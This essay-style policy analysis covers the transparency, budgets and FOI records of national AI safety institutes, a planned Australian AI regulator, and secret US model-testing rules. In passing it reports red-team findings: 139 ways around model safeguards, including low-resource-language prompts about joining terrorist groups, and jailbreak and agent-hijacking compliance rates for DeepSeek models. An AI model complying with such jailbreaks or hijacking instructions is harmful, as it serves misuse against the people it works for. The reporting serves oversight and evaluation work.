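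On 10 November Albanese announced that Australia would create an AI safety regulator. He called the direct effects of the breach minor but said that a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious. The regulator would enforce duties on every frontier AI company that wanted to operate in Australia. Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026) lists six of them:

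- protect models during development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent safety and security evaluations
- tell the government quickly about incidents
- publish safety and governance frameworks
- keep up with the standards as they change

The institute would get a larger role under this plan without becoming the regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that officials said the institute would carry out the independent assessments of models. The regulator could penalise a company that refused an assessment. Arab 48 describes the institute's role more loosely, as providing the regulator with technical expertise. The legislation will have to settle whether the institute does every assessment itself or sometimes relies on outside experts.

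If the law follows the first description, Australia's testers would no longer depend entirely on companies' goodwill. A developer that wanted Australian customers would have to let somebody examine its model. The announcement did not specify whether the examination would happen before release. A company could avoid it by keeping the model out of Australia.

The institute may find it easier to keep companies' trust if a separate regulator imposes penalties, unless the institute passes everything it finds to that regulator. The government has not said what information the two would share.

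The EU's powers over general-purpose models have been in force since August, which is hard to reconcile with Albanese's description of Australia as a "first mover". Australia's regulator does not exist yet. Mayger (2026), in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, reported that the government was still writing the legislation. Ministers had not announced the size of the penalties or when the new duties would take effect.

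The plan also reverses government policy. In December 2025 the government said that existing laws would remain the foundation of its approach to AI, but promised to intervene if they proved inadequate. It had earlier abandoned work on the mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI that Ed Husic had promoted as industry minister. Readers of the December plan could not have predicted a dedicated regulator within a year, and the ministers who wrote it probably couldn't have either.

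The institute's budget is the most obvious problem. The government set it in December 2025 for a small advisory branch, not for a body that might have to assess every frontier model offered in Australia. Under that budget, the institute's funding will fall from A$10.5 million to A$7.8 million in July 2027, only months after the AI legislation is due in Parliament. Prins Ralson, the head of the Australian Computer Society, was right to ask where the plan included the people who would do this work. Unless ministers add money, companies may be required to accept tests that the institute cannot carry out quickly.

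On the same day, the government published 18 recommendations from its review of the Medicare incident and accepted all of them. One was to consider criminal penalties for serious breaches of AI rules. Another proposed an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop a model from causing harm. Accepting the recommendations did not create any new crimes. The government withheld the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The public therefore cannot see all of the evidence behind the recommendations.

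### The dates side by side

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources first released the November 2025 briefing and plan in May 2026. The February paper came out in a later FOI release.

| Date | What was public | What the government had on paper | When the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2025 | An institute to open early in 2026, with no cost or staff number | An outline plan, with scope, budget, roles and performance measures still to define or confirm | Total cost: 2 December 2025. Outline plan: May 2026, with passages removed. Staff number: still missing from the official page in June 2026 |
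| 2 December 2025 | A$29.9 million, with no period given | Probably the four-year funding measure, not yet published | Later in December 2025, in the budget update |
| February 2026 | A$29.8 million over four years, and a plan for the institute to support regulators | A branch with three functions, four teams and no statutory powers | After May 2026, in the later FOI release. The section on progress is still secret |
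| 30 April 2026 | A promise that the institute would be running early in the year | A target for in-house frontier testing by this date | Partly by June 2026, when the official page mentioned in-house specialists. The date of the first in-house frontier test is still unknown |
| 18 June 2026 | Nothing about the Medicare breach | No notice from OpenAI | September 2026, after OpenAI's email |
| 15 July 2026 | An Office of AI, with legislation due early in 2027 | Unknown | Still open: no detailed division of work between the office and the institute |
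| 10 November 2026 | A planned regulator, six duties for companies and 18 review recommendations | The full review and unfinished legislation | Still open in early December 2026 |

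## Why the public learns little at first, and sometimes later

When Australian ministers announced their institute, officials were still working out its staffing, so nobody could have said how many people it would employ. Ministers had probably settled the total cost but withheld it for a week. The yearly figures then appeared in a long budget document. Someone following the news would have seen only that all three details were missing, not why.

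### Undecided, withheld or hard to find

The public may not know something about an institute because nobody has decided it yet, because officials have decided it but are withholding the decision, or because they have published it where few people look. In the first case a reader can only wait, but in the second they can challenge the refusal to disclose, and in the third they can search for the document.

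A dated internal paper that lists a matter as work still to do is good evidence that the matter was undecided at the time. The Australian plan of November 2025, for example, listed the institute's scope this way. Similarly, a job advertisement for a director shows that the post is vacant.

Withholding is easiest to recognise when a finished document is confirmed to exist. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems in a NIST exercise and found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. NIST completed a report on the exercise but never published it, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Unnamed people told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. That explanation is uncertain, but the report was not held back for being unfinished.

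Public information that is hard to find is often in budget tables, answers to parliamentary committees or notes attached to spending laws. For example, the words "up to" before the American centre's $10 million come from an explanatory statement that few reporters quote.

An FOI request can often show which of these explanations applies. If officials reply that they hold no such document, the matter is probably undecided, or nobody wrote the decision down. If they cite an exemption, they hold a document and are withholding it. If they send a link, the information was already public. The method fails when officials refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, which all three countries' laws allow in some cases, mostly involving security.

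### Announcements that run ahead of plans

Ministers want something to announce at a summit, while other governments and the press are paying attention. The summit has a fixed date, but setting up an institute has no such deadline. In Australia, for example, officials sent ministers a draft media release on 20 and 21 November 2025, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and finished the briefing on how to set up the institute on 24 November. The international network of institutes was due to meet on 4 and 5 December, which gave Australia another reason to announce before then.

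Budget calendars cause a different delay. In Britain, Canada and Australia, finance ministers like to hold back agreed figures until budget day. In the United States, the executive often does not know the figure because Congress has not yet voted on it.

Recruitment usually takes longest. The Australian department warned that recruiting staff and buying computer systems would take several months and slow down over the summer holidays. In its plan's column for dependencies and risks, "recruitment interest" is one of the few entries left visible. Until a director arrives, there may be nobody to approve a work plan, and any plan officials publish before then may not last.

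The table tests these explanations on three institutes, with Britain for comparison. It counts days from each government's first announcement.

| Institute | First announcement | First published budget | Director | Work plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 7 April 2024 | Same day; the five-year period followed after 9 days | Apparently not named by the launch on day 219 | 219 days, in outline |
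| United States | 1 November 2023 | 129 days | 98 days | 202 days |
| France | 31 January 2025 | None of its own | None: two government bodies steer it | Broad themes on the day, with no dated programme |
| United Kingdom | 26 October 2023 | Already public, for the earlier Taskforce | Chair already in place | 7 days |

Canada announced its institute in a package that the government released shortly before the April 2024 budget, so the public knew from the start that it would receive C$50 million (about US$37 million). Over the next seven months, officials had to arrange the institute's work with two research bodies. It opened in November, eight days before the network's first meeting in San Francisco, and the date of that meeting probably influenced when they finished.

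The American institute fits the timing explanation best. The Commerce Department announced it on the first day of the Bletchley Park summit, a month into a financial year for which Congress had not yet passed spending bills. The institute's first appropriation became law in March 2024. Elizabeth Kelly had become director in February, and the institute published its strategic vision 104 days after her appointment, on the day the Seoul summit opened. The summits seem to have determined when the institute was announced and when it published its first plan.

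France announced its institute ten days before it hosted the next summit, in Paris. The institute had no budget because of its design, not because of the timing. The government had decided not to create a new legal body, and the member agencies already had their own money, so there was no reason to expect a budget figure later.

Timing therefore explains the dates of announcements well, but it only partly explains the later gaps in what the public was told. The summit did little harm where a team already existed, as in Britain, because ministers could describe work that was under way. The same political deadline left Americans waiting more than six months for a plan.

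### What the section numbers mean

Officials may withhold information even after they have made a decision and hired the staff. The section numbers marking the redactions in the Australian papers refer to the Freedom of Information Act 1982. British and American laws protect similar interests, though the categories do not match exactly.

| What the government is protecting | Australia | United Kingdom | United States |
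|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet or presidential discussions | Section 34 | Section 35 | Exemption 5 (presidential communications) |
| Advice and opinions from officials | Section 47C | Sections 35 and 36 | Exemption 5 (deliberative process) |
| National security and foreign relations | Section 33 | Sections 23, 24 and 27 | Exemption 1, and often Exemption 3 |
| The running of an agency | Section 47E | Section 36 | No general equivalent |
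| Company secrets and confidential business information | Sections 45, 47 and 47G | Sections 41 and 43 | Exemption 4 |
| Irrelevant or personal details | Section 22 for irrelevant material, section 47F for privacy | Section 40 for personal data | Exemption 6 for privacy |

Section 34 is meant to let ministers argue in private and then defend a decision together. The mark "s 34(3)" covers material that would reveal a Cabinet deliberation or decision whose existence the government has not officially disclosed. In the November briefing it appears directly under a heading about announcing the institute, which is fairly good evidence that ministers had discussed something and were withholding it. The decision to create an institute was already public knowledge when the department released the paper, so the missing lines presumably concern some other Cabinet business, perhaps the money or the timing.

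Section 47C is harder to interpret. It protects opinions, advice and recommendations, but not purely factual material, on the theory that officials write less frankly if they expect their words to become public. An official can give advice before a decision or comment on it afterwards, so a section 47C mark does not show whether the matter was settled.

The mark "s 33(a)(i)" means that the department thought release could damage Australia's security. It appears next to the passage on recruitment and, with section 47C, over most of the February 2026 account of progress. A testing team that works with intelligence agencies may well have security arrangements worth keeping secret. Section 47E(d) protects the proper and efficient running of an agency. The department used section 22 mostly to remove staff names and phone numbers, so a page covered in "s 22" marks is usually missing little of substance.

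Some exemptions are stronger than others. Under sections 47C and 47E, Australian officials must release the material unless doing so at that time would be against the public interest, and they may not count embarrassment to the government as a reason to refuse. A request refused under these sections may therefore succeed if it is made again after a launch. Sections 33 and 34 have no public interest test. Most of the British exemptions in the table also require officials to weigh the public interest, but anything GCHQ supplied is exempt under section 23 regardless. This affects the British institute because its close partner, the National Cyber Security Centre, is part of GCHQ.

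American freedom of information law has no general public interest test, but since 2016 an agency has normally had to foresee real harm from releasing a record before withholding it. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cyber security policy at the White House, says in its *2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026) that it confirms in its reply letters that it has considered this. The law does not cover the president's immediate staff, but it does cover ONCD. If the American centre's officials move there, their records should still be open to requests, though the government may find it easier to claim that the records contain advice to the president.

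Company confidentiality can keep information secret even when the government does not object to releasing it. Model access agreements may restrict what testers can say, and exemptions such as section 43 and Exemption 4 then protect the same information from FOI requests.

The simplest reason for secrecy is that most institutes have no legal duty to publish anything about their work, so they need no exemption to withhold it. Officials also have a reason not to publish, since a report risks objections from companies, ministers and security agencies. Freedom of information laws only partly correct this, because people have to know enough about the work to ask for it.

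### The American centre stops publishing

The British and American institutes both test models under voluntary agreements, but the public has recently learned far more from the British one. Its reports on Claude Mythos Preview gave the number of attempts, the steps completed and the weaknesses of the simulation.

The American centre used to publish detailed results too. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on that model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their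 task. Some of the benchmarks were public, so outsiders could repeat part of the work.

Administration officials halted such reports in June 2026 while they implemented that month's executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story published in Hindustan Times. White House officials also had the centre take down its May announcement of testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI. The centre kept testing models for the government, and two sources told Transformer that its research continued, so the findings were being withheld from the public.

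The halt is odd because the administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 directs the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models. The results had also suited the administration, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the DeepSeek report proved that "American AI dominates". A struggle over who controls model testing is therefore a more likely explanation than dislike of the findings. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, some officials viewed the halt as a sign that the cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and his allies wanted more say.

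Budd asked on 26 June for the centre's research to be published where possible, before the August date ABC News gives for Congress's questions about the halt. He argued that developers and businesses could use findings about security flaws in Chinese models to avoid them. Ro Khanna followed on 13 August. His office's summary, House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), says the centre had stopped publishing information on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship. Readers had therefore lost a type of result they used to get, such as the 2025 finding that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

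The narrower complaint suggests that the halt was not total, and the findings of the joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 became public. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research", which was too broad even for the preceding months. On 24 November the centre released draft guidance on measuring uplift, but guidance on methods does not show how a particular model performed. There is no sign that the centre had resumed regular publication of model assessments by early December.

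The stated reason for the halt looks weaker with time. If the halt was meant to last only while officials carried out the June order, August was an obvious time to end it, because the order's main framework was completed then. In November the White House replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer (Hindustan Times, *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*). She may take a different view of publication, but her appointment alone is not evidence that she does.

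### The unpublished White House framework

On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had completed the voluntary framework for early model access that the June order called for. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that there was no plan to publish it.

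The order classifies the process for measuring models' cyber abilities, but it neither requires nor forbids the government to publish the framework. Officials defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the document was still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). In TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a White House spokesperson said officials did not have to "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

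The framework was still unpublished on 10 September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* pointed out that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or even say that one had taken place. The public knew that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model only because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said so.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, had requested the framework in August. It sued on 1 September, arguing that the government was choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which products companies could release (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement about the request that month, and the group narrowed it to four kinds of record.

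The government answered on 30 October, 84 days after the request. ONCD had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but it bases its account on the letter and index that Protect Democracy posted, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal.

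The public still learned something from the refusal, because the government had to describe what it was withholding. American agencies do this in a Vaughn index, a list of withheld records and the exemptions claimed for each. The index in this case shows that the framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. A finished, dated text weakens the claim that the document was still changing, though the government could have revised it later.

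Another 28 records, mostly emails, are notices to AI companies about which "trusted partners" could use a restricted model before its release. The earliest is dated 25 June, more than a month before the framework. Anthropic restored access to its Mythos 5 model for a group of trusted partners on 26 June, so the government was probably choosing partners before it had finished writing the rules. The index lists no terms for joining Gold Eagle, the software vulnerability scheme, although Protect Democracy had asked for them. The terms may not have existed in writing, or the search may have missed them.

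Some of the legal reasons are stronger than others. Exemption 4 fits the emails well, since the government says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists. Exemption 1 covers only properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's remark if the remark was about the framework itself. For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law mainly protects threat information that companies share with officials, so it seems a less obvious fit for rules that the government wrote for a testing scheme. ONCD also cited Exemption 5, which covers presidential communications, legal advice and internal deliberation. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims by 6 November, and the framework does not appear to have been published since.

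### How much secrecy is justified

The case for secrecy is strongest for the content of tests. Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that keeping the government's cyber benchmark secret stops adversaries from working out which attacks it can and cannot detect. Similarly, some of the 139 methods in the unpublished NIST study got a model to explain in languages such as Russian and Gujarati how to join terrorist groups. Publishing the exact prompts before the developers had fixed the problem would have helped people seeking to misuse the model.

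Companies also need some protection, because a developer that expects officials to reveal its customers or launch date may stop cooperating with voluntary testing. The argument about frank advice has some force too. If the Australian officials had expected their column of risks to be published in full, they might have left out the serious ones, and ministers would have been worse informed.

But none of this requires hiding how a testing scheme works. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that an outside test can reassure people only if they know who did it and by what standard, and that a company's approval may otherwise look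 like a political favour. Secrecy also makes it easier to grant real favours. Critics quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, feared that the government was quietly deciding who got a head start.

To hold officials accountable, Congress also needs to know how they use the powers it has given them. In a letter of 3 August, five senators asked for the standards and legal authority behind restrictions on AI models, and were willing to accept a classified annex (U.S. Senate, 2026). They also argued that American customers and allies might turn to Chinese models if access to American ones could end without notice. That is plausible, since a company can plan around a strict rule more easily than an unknown one, but their evidence was weak. It included a rise in one Chinese company's share price, which could have had other causes.

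Withholding results from the public also harms the science. Sceptics could try to reproduce the figures in the DeepSeek report, at least those on the public benchmarks. When a centre gives its results only to officials, a mistake in the method may last much longer because few people can notice it.

Most of the disagreement is about whether officials can separate the dangerous parts of a document from the rest. The Australian department released an edited version of a briefing classified as protected Cabinet material, and readers still learned the timetable and the main tasks. ONCD claimed that it could not safely release any part of its 60 pages. The American papers may be more sensitive, since they concern named companies and cyber security, but seven pages of rules very likely contain at least one harmless paragraph. The critics have the better argument on the framework, while the government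 has the better one on the benchmark and, for now, the customer lists.

Governments can normally publish the following without helping an attacker:

- the annual budget, divided by year and by type of spending, but without prices still under negotiation
- the number of staff and vacancies, but not the names of people in sensitive posts
- the legal basis for each power that officials use, but not their lawyers' private advice
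- the models tested and the dates, after any confidential launch
- the definition of a covered model, and how a company can challenge a decision about its own

Publishing the criteria for passing a test requires more care. Homeland Security Newswire favors publishing them, but a developer that knew an exact threshold might adjust a model to score just below it. A government could describe the kinds of ability it measures but keep the questions and cut-off scores secret.

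### Reading a new announcement

An announcement is good evidence that ministers have approved an idea and usually that they have chosen a host body. It is much weaker evidence about anything that depends on a law, a budget vote or someone who has not yet been hired.

| What the announcement says | What a reader may infer | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The government will create an institute | Ministers have approved the plan | A policy paper, order or statute with a list of tasks |
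| The institute will receive a sum of money | Ministers have agreed a total or will ask for one | A budget table by year or an appropriation, then the accounts |
| It will test frontier models | Testing is an aim | A dated evaluation that names the model and the method |
| It has agreements with AI companies | The companies will cooperate in some way | The text of the agreements, or a company document describing the institute's tests |
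| It will make sure companies obey the law | Very little about its powers | A statute that gives it powers, or a statement that it has none |
| It will open by a certain date | Officials have a target | The appointment of a director and a published work plan |

The Super Intelligence Force is a recent example. President Trump's announcement of 4 October 2026 named its leaders and said whom it would report to, but readers could not tell what the group could order anyone to do. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the choice of Jay Clayton to lead it but said nobody yet knew what authority Clayton would have or whether the role included reviewing advanced models, according to MeriTalk. A published order or charter would settle both points, unlike a press release about a meeting.

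Earlier launches suggest roughly how long to wait. A budget figure should appear by the next budget or appropriation. The American institute, which started without a team already in place, took just over three months to get a director and nearly seven to publish a plan. After a year without a plan, "not yet decided" is a poor excuse, and it is reasonable to file an FOI request for a specific document, such as the work plan or the latest staffing table. If officials refuse because the advice is still under discussion, the same request may succeed once the government has announced its decision.
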